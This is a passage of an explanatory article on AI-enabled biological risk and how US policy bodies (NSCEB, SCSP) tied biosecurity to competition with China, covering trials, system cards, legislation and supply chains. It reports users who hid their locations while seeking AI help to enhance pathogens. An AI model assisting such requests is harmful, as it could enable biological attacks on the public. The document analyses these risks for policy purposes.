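# AI-enabled biological risk and US–China competition in biotechnology

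## What AI-enabled biological risk is and how China entered the discussion

AI-enabled biological risk is the possibility that an AI system helps someone cause biological harm, such as an outbreak of disease, that the person could not have caused without it or could have caused only with more time and training. Most of the debate concerns deliberate misuse, but the term also covers accidents. The same systems speed up work on drugs, vaccines and crops. People in Washington use the shorthand AIxBio for the overlap of AI and biotechnology, including both benefits and risks.

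Since about 2021, US commissions, think tanks and members of Congress have argued for protection against biological threats largely as part of a contest with China for leadership in biotechnology and AI.

### Two kinds of AI system

A general-purpose model is a large AI model, such as a chatbot, that learns from a broad range of text and other data and can give advice on many subjects, including biology. A biological AI model learns from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and predicts or designs biological molecules. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), treats the two kinds of model as separate problems and gives a set of recommendations for each.

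The worry about general-purpose models is that they might make more people capable of doing harm. Someone with little training could ask a chatbot questions that they would otherwise need a knowledgeable colleague to answer.

Biological AI models raise a different concern, about what people who already have the skill could make with them. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which DeepMind released in 2021. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape, usually to within the width of an atom, according to *What Is Biotechnology, and How Will It Shape America's Future?* by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created to study the field. DeepMind could build AlphaFold because biologists had spent decades filling a database with protein structures, most of which they had worked out one at a time.

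Newer models can help with design as well as prediction. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two DNA models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to help compose complete genomes, and 16 of the designs became working viruses that infect and kill the bacterium E. coli. The worry is that a trained biologist could one day use such a model to design something dangerous that nobody has found in nature, though someone would still have to build and test it. The article also points out that a relatively small model can do this sort of work, so a rule that applies only above some amount of computing power may not cover it.

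The two kinds of system have started to overlap. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, the company's general-purpose models can now design new proteins using only reasoning and ordinary code, and an internal research model matched or beat specialized models on many design tasks. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to five targets. However, specialized models had helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, and predicting a complete protein structure remained a clear weakness. OpenAI also has a version for life scientists, GPT-Rosalind-6, whose safeguards include "trust-based access", according to the company's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). A policy that covers only chatbots, or only specialized biological tools, could quickly become outdated.

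### How strong the evidence is in 2026

The most direct public test of whether chatbots help untrained people in a real laboratory is a randomized trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025. About half could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together modelled demanding virology work, and the people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

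Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, the main measure (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant across all participants. In a pooled analysis added afterwards, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps, even when they did not finish.

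So few participants finished that the trial rules out less than its headline figures suggest. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as anyone acting alone would, so succeeding in the trial would not have shown that they could do the same outside it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models, specialized tools and more practised users might do better.

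It is still unclear why AI helped so little. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which fits the idea that people learn laboratory skills by watching and doing. But SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the research organization RAND later reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Better chatbots would change little if hands-on skill was the main obstacle, but if wrong advice was a large part of the problem, this mid-2025 result will quickly become outdated as models improve.

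For newer models, the main evidence comes from system cards, in which developers describe a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare expert talent that Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, places the model between CB-1 and CB-2, with some uncertainty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reaches the same conclusion because the newer model still had several of the weaknesses that had counted against Mythos 5.1.

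In November Anthropic released a successor in two versions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organizations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic again decided that the model fell short of CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes passages from the model's card that describe expert teams working with it for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found the model poor at judging what was new. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision but thought it makes such decisions too loosely, because it has not made clear what higher score would have reached CB-2.

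OpenAI grades models as "High" or "Critical". In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, High meant roughly that a model could help novices create known threats, and Critical that it could help experts create new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has separate biological tests for each grade. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's determination that both models meet the High threshold for biology and chemistry. He doubted that they deserved a Critical rating, but was not confident. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, describes Astra in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) as highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump.

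The trial found little help for novices, while the system cards report models that could help people with basic training. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different things. The trial tested novices using mid-2025 models at a laboratory bench, while the cards cover models a year newer and rely on written tests, exercises with experts and the developers' own judgement. A developer may also treat a model as having crossed a threshold as a precaution.

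There is some evidence that people have tried to misuse AI in biology. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (quoted in CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) describes five such cases, in which users hid their countries while asking for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases show interest, some of it from trained people, but they don't show that anyone built a weapon. Quite a few scientists think present safeguards are enough, according to *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (MIT Technology Review, Japanese edition). Sella Nevo of RAND, quoted in Hindustan Times, says that nobody knows exactly how fast these capabilities will advance or who will try to exploit them first, and that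 the time to build defenses is now.

### What "biosecurity" means, and where China comes in

Several similar words recur in this debate:

- Biosafety is preventing accidental infection or release in work with biological agents.
- Biosecurity, in its older sense, is preventing the deliberate misuse of biology.
- Biodefense is detecting, treating and recovering from biological attacks and outbreaks.
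- The bioeconomy is the part of the economy that makes goods and services with biological processes, from insulin to engineered seeds.

In recent American usage, "biosecurity" has also come to mean keeping biotechnology supply chains and biological data out of Chinese hands. Both meanings appear in one list of NSCEB recommendations, under the heading "Out-innovate our strategic competitors". According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025), NSCEB recommended there that Congress keep certain US biological data from China and develop biosafety and biosecurity tools against harm from biotechnology. Congress later named a law the BIOSECURE Act, though it restricts federal purchases from certain foreign biotechnology firms and does not regulate pathogens.

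China had also broadened the meaning of "biosecurity". In 2020, Xi Jinping called for biosecurity to become part of the national security system, and China passed a biosecurity law later that year. According to NSCEB, the law set up a national information bank with which companies must share their "biosecurity data and materials", a phrase that, read broadly, would cover all clinical trial data.

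A serious argument for the wider meaning is that a country that cannot make its own medicines is badly placed in an epidemic. NSCEB cites a 2024 industry survey in which 79% of US biopharmaceutical companies depended on Chinese contractors for manufacturing. But the wider meaning also makes it harder to tell what a "biosecurity" bill would fund, which might be checks on orders of synthetic DNA or a drug factory.

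China entered the American discussion partly through the pandemic. NSCEB accuses China of withholding critical information and samples in the early stages of COVID-19. The commission's larger argument is that biotechnology is the "next battlefield" between the two countries, and that the best deterrent against biological weapons is for the United States to master the technology so that it can prevent, detect and respond to any biological event. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit chaired by Eric Schmidt, works on US–China competition in technology more broadly.

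If NSCEB is right about deterrence, funding American biotechnology also helps protect against biological weapons. The argument seems strongest against a rival government, which has something to lose. It is less obvious how a US lead over China would deter a lone novice with a chatbot, although better detection and faster vaccines would help against any attacker. Besides competition, NSCEB recommends working with other countries on biosafety and biosecurity standards, "including China where prudent".

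### Timeline

- **Early 2020:** COVID-19 spreads from China to the rest of the world.
- **Late 2020:** China enacts its biosecurity law.
- **December 2021:** Congress creates NSCEB through the annual defense law.
- **8 April 2025:** NSCEB publishes its final report, with 49 recommendations to Congress.
- **December 2025:** The BIOSECURE Act becomes law as part of the annual defense bill.
- **February 2026:** Hong and colleagues publish the laboratory trial of novices.
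- **September 2026:** Anthropic discloses the five cases of suspected biological misuse of Claude.
- **24 September 2026:** Trump and Xi meet; Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* urges them to start work on AI and bioweapons.
- **November 2026:** News outlets report new US rules on ordering synthetic DNA.
- **2 December 2026:** SecureBio publishes its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra.

Two disputes run through this history. The first is whether competitive framing, meaning presenting a policy chiefly as a way to stay ahead of China, brought biosecurity more money and attention than it would otherwise have had, and if so, in which sense of "biosecurity". The second is whether talk of a race weakened the case for restraint on AI models that could help someone cause biological harm. Restraint here means deliberately not building, releasing or fully opening a capability, or withholding data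 from it, because of the harm it could do.

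## How Washington institutions joined biosecurity to competition with China

In April 2023, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) argued at length for treating protection against biological threats as part of a contest with China. NSCEB did the same two years later. SCSP's chair, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was also one of NSCEB's 11 commissioners.

### SCSP's biotechnology plan

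SCSP grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 and Schmidt chaired. When the commission closed in 2021, Schmidt founded SCSP to continue its work across a wider range of technologies. The commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, became SCSP's chief executive.

SCSP's *National Action Plan for U.S. Leadership in Biotechnology* (2023) belongs to a series of plans, each about a technology in which SCSP wants the United States to lead. SCSP regarded the years to 2030 as the critical period and sorted its recommendations into eight groups:

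1. Research "moonshots": an open library of non-human genomes, a national biodefense system and a fully synthetic cell.
2. Incentives to manufacture at scale, with a goal of 100 essential medicines made in the United States by 2028.
3. Support for university centers, national laboratories and manufacturing institutes.
4. Infrastructure, including a global early-warning network for disease, a national biobank and laboratories that scientists can operate remotely.
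5. Training for American workers and easier immigration for scientists, including those from China.
6. Secure supplies of equipment such as fermentation tanks and DNA sequencers.
7. A manufacturing alliance with other democracies, and a clear US position on when to cooperate with rivals.
8. "Run Faster with Guardrails", on regulation and security.

The biodefense system in the first group was "Medshield", which would watch for biological threats around the clock and respond to them. It would combine a global "radar" for outbreaks with rapid vaccines and treatments, faster clinical trials and faster manufacturing. SCSP compared it to NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missiles and aircraft, and wanted the Defense Department to oversee it. SCSP argued that with one accountable leader, the country would not have to improvise an emergency program in every crisis, as it had with Operation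 Warp Speed for COVID-19 vaccines. Medshield would be useful in any outbreak, natural or deliberate, so the case for it depends very little on rivalry with China.

China matters much more to SCSP's proposal on genomic data. SCSP wanted a national biobank that would combine government and private collections of human, animal and plant genomes, an idea it took from the AI commission's final report. The biobank would give researchers better data for AI and make them less reliant on BGI, a Chinese company that SCSP described as the world's largest genetic research organization. SCSP complained that American institutions had treated genomic data as a commodity to send to the lowest bidder rather than as a strategic resource.

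Only one of the four recommendations under "Run Faster with Guardrails" is mainly about preventing dangerous uses of biology. In 8.1, SCSP asked for regulation that accounts for risk while rewarding competition, for example through faster approval of medicines made in the United States. In 8.2, it asked the White House to review the ties between American and Chinese life sciences, weighing the harm of overly broad restrictions against the risk of losing more of the market to China. SCSP said no sufficiently comprehensive assessment of that kind existed. Recommendation 8.3 was to stop American institutions from awarding contracts to BGI and to limit the company's growth with export controls, sanctions and other tools.

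The exception is 8.4, in which SCSP wanted industry and government to build security into laboratory equipment and software, for example with controls that prevent machines from printing dangerous DNA without authorization. SCSP also wanted them to draw up a comprehensive list of hazardous sequences that software could check for.

SCSP also brought China into this recommendation. In an endnote, it gave the International Gene Synthesis Consortium as an example of such work, because its members check both orders and customers under a common protocol. But BGI, a large Chinese company, took part in the consortium, and SCSP thought someone should evaluate whether the protocol was safe from manipulation. Excluding BGI might address that worry but could also leave it with less reason to check its orders.

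AI has only a small part in the safeguards in SCSP's plan, which came out about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. SCSP suggested that models for predicting molecular structure and function could help identify hazardous sequences, but it proposed no limits on the models.

By April 2024 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) had published an interim report and a separate paper of policy options for AIxBio, the combination of AI and biotechnology. Four organizations that work on biosecurity in its older sense of preventing pandemics and misuse sent joint comments, *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues, 2024). They were the Federation of American Scientists, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biological program and the Scowcroft Institute. The Johns Hopkins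 center announced the comments with a headline that biosecurity leaders "commend" the commission's work and make further recommendations. So at least some of the people who worry most about pandemics and misuse were willing to work through a commission on technological leadership.

### NSCEB's two-track strategy

According to NSCEB's final report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), Congress asked the commission to review what emerging biotechnology means for national security and recommend ways to "preserve American dominance in this field". Competition was therefore part of its mandate from the start, and the commissioners had to fit biosecurity into it.

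NSCEB did its research from April 2023, the month of SCSP's plan, to February 2025. It interviewed more than 1,800 people from over 30 countries, visited sites across the United States and reviewed classified and public material. All 11 commissioners agreed on the final text, though this does not mean that the people they interviewed did.

Much of what NSCEB proposed resembles SCSP's plan. SCSP had wanted a library of non-human genomes, and NSCEB proposed sequencing the plants, animals and microbes on American public lands. Both wanted to build up biological data as a strategic resource, expand remote laboratories and attract foreign scientists. These similarities do not prove that NSCEB took the ideas from SCSP, which had itself pointed to earlier models such as the UK Biobank and the Earth BioGenome Project.

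NSCEB's 49 recommendations do not include Medshield or any other national system to detect and respond to outbreaks. NSCEB explained that many biological threats exist without biotechnology, and that it did not want to duplicate the work of groups such as the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. It argued that its proposals for data, pilot factories and research would still help Americans make medicines against biological threats. This division of labor was reasonable for a commission on biotechnology, but it left the most direct form of biodefense out of the recommendations NSCEB then took to Congress.

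NSCEB warned that China was "quickly ascending to biotechnology dominance". Based on its research and consultations, it judged that the United States had to act within three years or risk a setback from which it might never recover. It proposed a "two-track strategy" to "make America innovate faster, and slow China down".

NSCEB recommended speeding up US biotechnology through simpler regulation, better data and laboratories, and at least $15 billion of federal money over five years to attract private capital. It also wanted to slow China by restricting Chinese access to American biological data, investment and government supply chains. It cited US policy on semiconductors as a precedent.

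The 49 recommendations fall under six headings, which NSCEB calls pillars:

| Pillar | Number of recommendations | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Make biotechnology a national priority | 3 | A coordination office in the White House |
| Help companies grow | 13 | Simpler rules, an investment fund, pilot factories, a ban on certain Chinese suppliers |
| Use biotechnology for defense | 10 | Factories for military needs, ethical principles, limits on US investment in some Chinese biotechnology |
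| Out-innovate competitors | 9 | A network of biological data, new research centers, protection against misuse |
| Build the workforce | 7 | Training for federal and private workers, new green cards |
| Work with allies | 7 | Joint research, data sharing, common standards |

Most of the dangers NSCEB describes are things a rival government might do. Its executive summary opens with an imagined crisis over Taiwan, in which Beijing cuts off the American supply of a Chinese cancer cure. It later describes four things that could happen if the United States fails to act: enhanced enemy soldiers, microbes that eat away at bridges and buildings, a disease aimed at American crops, and a shortage of medicines. None of the four is an outbreak among people, although NSCEB asks elsewhere what would happen if an adversary engineered pathogens and used them.

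### Where misuse fits in NSCEB's report

Recommendation 4.4a, under the fourth pillar, is the only one of NSCEB's 49 recommendations that deals mainly with accidents and misuse. NSCEB made it one of 18 top priorities, which it worded as things Congress "must" rather than "should" do.

NSCEB criticized the existing system for spreading rules on dangerous pathogens, laboratory safety and synthetic DNA across several agencies, many of which see the work as peripheral to their main job. Laboratories face repeated inspections on different schedules that cover the same questions. The government took 13 years to update its guidance on gene synthesis screening, in which DNA manufacturers check customers' identities and orders, and 10 years to modernize its oversight of research that could make pathogens more dangerous. As of February 2025, the screening standards were still voluntary. NSCEB also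 found that the government does not routinely evaluate its safeguards, so it does not know how much safety they provide or how much innovation they prevent.

The formal wording of 4.4a is vague. It tells Congress to direct the executive branch to "advance safe, secure, and responsible biotechnology research and innovation". The accompanying text has a much more definite proposal, which NSCEB calls "one solution": a single new body for biosafety and biosecurity, preferably in the Commerce Department. It would have five tasks:

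- find emerging risks and gaps in oversight, partly through a no-fault reporting system and a channel for whistleblowers;
- pay for research on safety and security, including software that judges how worrying an unfamiliar DNA sequence or organism is;
- develop good practice and encourage laboratories to adopt it;
- take over and update the existing rules, enforce gene synthesis screening and license laboratories at the two highest levels of containment;
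- work with other countries to prevent misuse.

Enforced screening and laboratory licenses would protect against careless scientists and terrorists as well as rival states. A single body could update the rules faster than several agencies with other priorities.

The choice of department is more debatable. NSCEB preferred Commerce because the department promotes innovation, has experience setting technical standards and pays attention to security. But a department meant to help an industry grow may be reluctant to slow it down. NSCEB wanted the new body to both support innovators and regulate them, but did not explain what should happen when those roles conflict.

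It is also unclear how much the new body would deal with AI. NSCEB named AI-powered protein design as one reason old safeguards must change, and it proposed laboratory testing of "equipment and advanced tools", which might include biological AI models. None of the five tasks mentions checking such a model before release.

NSCEB supported working with other countries on safety standards, "including China where prudent", because better standards could reduce biological threats wherever they come from. But it gave no test of what counts as prudent. SCSP had noticed the same difficulty in 2023, when it recommended that the government tell companies and allies where cooperation with rivals was worth the risk. Without such a test, officials who supported cooperation in principle could still reject every proposal.

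### How a recommendation becomes law

NSCEB could only advise, so it needed members of Congress to take up its proposals. Four of its commissioners were themselves members: Senators Todd Young (Republican), who was the chair, and Alex Padilla (Democrat), and Representatives Stephanie Bice (Republican) and Ro Khanna (Democrat). NSCEB therefore had a possible sponsor from each party in each chamber before it published anything, whereas a commission made up only of outside experts has to look for sponsors after it reports.

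By law, NSCEB was due to dissolve in October 2026, 18 months after publication. It planned to spend that time helping legislators introduce and pass bills. For example, in recommendation 2.4a NSCEB had asked Congress to make the Department of Homeland Security cover biotechnology under "critical infrastructure", the category for systems the country cannot do without. On 24 September 2026 NSCEB announced two bills on the subject, according to the National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure*. Young and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, introduced them in the Senate, and Bice, Khanna and Scott Peters, another Democrat, introduced them in the House.

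One of these bills would give the department 45 days to develop and carry out a work plan for protecting biotechnology and biomanufacturing. The other would have the department's cybersecurity agency coordinate the security of genetic data systems. Both concern biosecurity in the newer sense of protecting the industry and its data from attackers, rather than stopping people from using biotechnology to cause harm.

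Committees can also press agencies to act without a new law. On 9 September 2026 two Republican chairs on the House science committee, Brian Babin and Rich McCormick, wrote to the Energy Department, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. They asked whether the agencies had carried out NSCEB's recommendations and what new powers or money the agencies needed, according to the National Law Review's *House Bill Seeks Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security* (2026). A week later McCormick's subcommittee held a hearing subtitled "Securing U.S. Leadership in a Global Race" (House Science Committee, *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity*, 2026).

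Most bills never get a vote of their own, but Congress has passed the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, every year for more than six decades. The House and Senate armed services committees each write a version, other members try to add proposals, and negotiators settle on a common text for both chambers to approve. A proposal included in that text doesn't need a separate vote. But the act mainly authorizes programs, and paying for them usually takes a separate spending bill.

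Congress created NSCEB through one defense bill and passed the BIOSECURE Act through another in December 2025. The Act is close to NSCEB's recommendation to ban certain Chinese suppliers, but NSCEB was not solely responsible for it, since members of Congress had introduced versions in 2024, before NSCEB's final report. Congress had not finished the next defense bill by mid-October 2026. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares a version that the full House had passed with one that had cleared only the Senate committee.

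### What had advanced by June 2026

Fourteen months after its final report, NSCEB published a scorecard that sets American action on five of its priorities beside what China has done. The American side of NSCEB's *U.S. vs. China* consists mostly of bills that members had introduced:

| Priority | American action | Stage in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy | National Biotechnology Initiative Act (April 2025) | Introduced in both chambers |
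| Regulation | Two bills to bring products to market sooner and improve risk assessment (September 2025) | Introduced in the Senate; a related provision went into a House spending bill |
| Infrastructure | $400 million for a network of pilot factories | Three sites announced, none operating |
| Investment | Independence Investment Fund Act (December 2025) | Introduced in the House |
| Data | Two bills to collect biological data and make it ready for AI (March 2026) | Introduced in both chambers |

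Congress appropriated the one large sum in the scorecard for fiscal years 2023 and 2024, before NSCEB's final report. For China, NSCEB listed partnerships with 43 companies to build pilot plants and a new five-year plan that prioritizes biotechnology. It concluded that China was carrying out NSCEB's own "playbook" faster than the United States was.

The National Biotechnology Initiative Act corresponds to NSCEB's first recommendation, to create a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the Executive Office of the President. Under NSCEB's proposal, the president would appoint a director, who would also hold a post in the White House budget office and oversee biotechnology spending across the government. The office would write a national strategy, assess how new biotechnologies could affect national security, guide research and simplify regulation. NSCEB does not list preventing misuse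 among the office's main duties, though the security assessments could cover it.

The scorecard has no row for recommendation 4.4a. The closest entry is on regulation and includes the aim of better assessing the risks of new technologies. The scorecard also omits the BIOSECURE Act, which had already become law. NSCEB chose the five priorities to put pressure on Congress, so the scorecard shows what it was pushing for most visibly a year after the report, rather than everything that had happened. A single safety and security body was not among those priorities.

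### Why some people defend the combination, and what can go wrong

Both parties support competing with China, which is the main practical reason for attaching biosecurity to that cause. It is harder to win support for preparing for an epidemic that may not come for years, so biosecurity measures may become law sooner if they are combined with a popular cause in a bill that passes every year. NSCEB regarded its mix of legislators as a "unique advantage". Khanna and Young had worked together on the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidized American semiconductor factories, and Khanna hoped the commission could repeat that success.

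NSCEB also argued that safety helps a country compete. When rules lag behind the science, it said, researchers may have to stop work unexpectedly and lose time, money and public trust. Clear, current rules would give companies more confidence to go ahead. On this view, a stronger biosecurity agency would help the United States compete with China, so legislators do not have to choose between safety and competitiveness.

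Others have presented the biotechnology race and the biological danger together. Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer whom SCSP had thanked for his advice, wrote in a Hoover Institution report that spreading biomanufacturing technology could eventually let "anyone, anywhere" obtain any toxin or pathogen, according to The Washington Times (2025). The newspaper's summary also describes a "winner-take-all" race in biotechnology set off by DNA printers and AI models. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, drew on NSCEB's authority in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, which opens with a quotation from the commission about detecting biological threats early.

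Critics of this approach respond that if the reason for acting is to beat China, that becomes the measure of success, and legislators can meet it without making an outbreak any less likely. A ban on Chinese suppliers or a new American drug factory counts as progress, while a safety body is easy to postpone because its work is mostly invisible.

Some of this has already happened, even in descriptions of NSCEB's own work. CSIS's *Understanding the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Report* summarizes all six pillars, but its summary of the fourth leaves out the safety and security body and covers only biological data, the need to keep that data from China, and research challenges. It mentions biosecurity only as a subject for international standards. Mondaq's *Biotechnology And National Security*, a 2026 survey for companies, lists biosecurity as one of Washington's three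 concerns about the industry, alongside supply chains and competition. Its main example is Chinese access to American genetic and health data. It discusses pathogens in connection with concern about laboratories, especially Chinese ones, after a House committee's report on an illegal laboratory that Chinese nationals had run in California.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues organized their report differently, around the stages of a biological emergency, with chapters on prevention, detection, attribution, response and resilience. The report also covers industry and supply chains, but as part of recovering from an attack or outbreak. A missing detection system would be obvious in a plan with that structure, but NSCEB's six pillars can all be complete without one.

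None of this shows that 4.4a would have done better on its own. A bill for a new biosecurity regulator that made no appeal to competition might have attracted few sponsors and failed to get into the defense bill. The critics have a stronger argument that tying biosecurity to competition leaves out some risks. One example is the Biotech Defense Act, which Representative Sheri Biggs introduced in October 2026. According to Bergeson & Campbell's *House Bills Targeting Chinese Technology In U.S. Defense Systems Would Address Biotechnology* (2026), the bill would make the Defense Department write a strategy that covers biological agents, supply chains and defensive research together. That could bring biodefense to the attention of planners who might otherwise ignore it. But the strategy would be about foreign adversaries, so it would not cover a terrorist group or a lone novice with a chatbot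 unless a foreign government was involved.

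## Whether biotechnology resembles the semiconductor industry

People who want tougher US policy on Chinese biotechnology often compare the industry with semiconductors. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict sales of advanced chip technology to China, and it has subsidized chip factories at home. They use the comparison to argue that China could make Americans dependent on its biotechnology products and then cut them off, and that Washington should therefore subsidize domestic production and deny technology to China. Even if they are right about the danger, these policies might not work, because a country can depend on Chinese suppliers without having anything that China would struggle to replace.

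### How people in Washington make the comparison

NSCEB expects China to follow the same "playbook" in biotechnology as in other strategic technologies: "steal", "scale" and "strangle". Chinese firms acquire foreign technology and expand with state support until they control the market, and then the government withholds supplies to get its way. The "steal" step includes legal purchases as well as theft. BGI, for example, bought the American sequencing company Complete Genomics in 2012.

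NSCEB's real example of the "strangle" step comes from the chip industry. In late 2024, China cut off American access to gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. NSCEB's biotechnology example is the fictional Taiwan crisis.

NSCEB also calls WuXi AppTec, which develops and makes drugs for other companies, the "Huawei equivalent for biotechnology". Huawei is the Chinese telecommunications company that the US government has tried to keep out of American networks and cut off from advanced chips. WuXi AppTec had 38,000 employees and almost $6 billion in revenue in 2023, and NSCEB says it grew with government support and technology from American firms it had bought. The Huawei label also suggests that the company serves the Chinese state. WuXi AppTec denies that it poses a security risk to any country, but *Red Genes* (Cheung, Hope and Mattis, 2024) argues that its ties to the Communist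 Party, army and government undermine that denial.

Others liken WuXi AppTec to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for designers such as Nvidia. As The Wire China explains, neither company designs the products it makes. But comparing WuXi AppTec to TSMC suggests a quite different policy from comparing it to Huawei. The United States tries to shut Huawei out, but it depends on TSMC and would suffer badly if it lost access.

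The proposed remedy is modeled on the CHIPS and Science Act and the export controls of 2022, which NSCEB credits with reviving advanced chipmaking in the United States and slowing China's progress. An opinion article in Time, *The U.S. Can’t Afford to Lose the Biotech Race with China*, warns that the United States could lose ground in biotechnology as it did in chips, where its share of world production fell from nearly 40% in 1990 to little more than 10%. NSCEB hopes that if the country acts early, it won't need to spend as much on biotechnology as it did on chips through the CHIPS Act.

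The House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party has led Congress's effort to draw up a "new playbook" for biotechnology, according to Asia Society's *Taking Stock of U.S.-China Biotechnology Competition*. A commentary from UTS, an Australian university, describes the resulting legislation as a natural continuation of earlier measures on semiconductors and AI, but cautions against cutting ties.

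### Suppliers and chokepoints

A chokepoint is a stage of production with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can halt every later stage. According to NSCEB, export controls work best when a technology passes through a chokepoint, only a small group of countries and companies can make it, and they all agree to withhold it. The resulting delay must also last long enough to be useful.

Advanced chips come close to meeting these conditions. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. TSMC has almost no major rivals at the next stage, manufacturing the chips.

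Biotechnology has many more suppliers, and their number varies a great deal from stage to stage. The most detailed public account is by Fluegel (2026), in *A Competitive Analysis of the Biomanufacturing Strategic Landscape and Technology Stack*, which covers the use of living cells to make products. These are its estimates for some of the main inputs:

| Input | Main suppliers | Leverage over buyers |
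|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceutical-grade bioreactors, the vessels in which cells make a drug | Four American and German companies, about 80% of the market | Considerable, but slow to take effect |
| Chromatography resins, which separate the product from the rest of the mixture | American, European and Japanese companies, more than 60% | High and immediate for resins that capture one specific target |
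| Enzymes for laboratory work on DNA | American, European and Japanese companies, more than 65% | Low, because substitutes exist |
| DNA sequencers | American, British and Chinese companies | Low, because each side has enough |
| Installed capacity for bulk products | Chinese companies, by some estimates up to 70% | High for products such as feed additives |
| Vitamins and amino acids that feed the cells | Chinese companies, with nearly complete control of many | High and immediate |

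The specialized resins come closest of anything in the table to an American-led chokepoint. Drug makers use them constantly and cannot easily switch, so losing them would stop production at once. A ban on new bioreactors would work more slowly, since factories could keep using the ones they had. A ban on sequencers would achieve very little because BGI, with strong government support, has caught up with Illumina, the American company that used to dominate ordinary sequencing. Western firms still lead in newer machines that read longer stretches of DNA.

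China's strongest position is in vitamins and amino acids. It is the only country that produces all the main commercial vitamins, while the United States lacks any domestic production of many important additives. An American ban on resin exports could therefore lead China to ban exports of the nutrients that American bioreactors need. Biotechnology resembles chips in this respect, since China could retaliate there by restricting exports of gallium and germanium.

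The evidence on medicines also supports the warning about dependence. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said in testimony to the US International Trade Commission that more than 700 active drug ingredients had at least one starting material that only China supplied (*China's State Support and Pricing Practices in the Biotechnology Sector*, 2026). China was the sole source of nearly 41% of the starting materials for ingredients approved in the United States. Even a factory in India may therefore rely on Chinese chemicals. CEPA, another Washington think tank, points to a draft revision of China's defense mobilization law that would let the state call on medical and health institutions in an emergency. The law could also apply to Western companies' supply chains and research in China.

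However, many of these starting materials are for pills and other drugs made by ordinary chemistry. Dependence on China for them means that China could disrupt American medicine, but it is weaker evidence of who controls the newer biotechnology that NSCEB wants to promote.

It is harder to show that WuXi is a chokepoint. WuXi AppTec and its sister company WuXi Biologics are the third- and fifth-largest contract drug developers and manufacturers in the world by revenue, according to Fluegel and Corvino's *The Empire of Wuxi*. The two largest are Lonza, which is Swiss, and Catalent, which is American, and the others in the top ten are from US partner countries. WuXi is difficult to replace because it can take a drug from early research to commercial production, and no single competitor does everything it does. This is a serious dependence, but WuXi has large competitors, so FDD is wrong to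 call the two companies "vertically integrated monopolies".

All these market shares are rough. Fluegel warns that most of the data concern pharmaceuticals and measure sales, while Chinese firms often care more about volume or control of supply than profit. The Western shares also combine several countries, and the United States could withhold far less without Germany, Japan and South Korea.

### Cost, copying and skill

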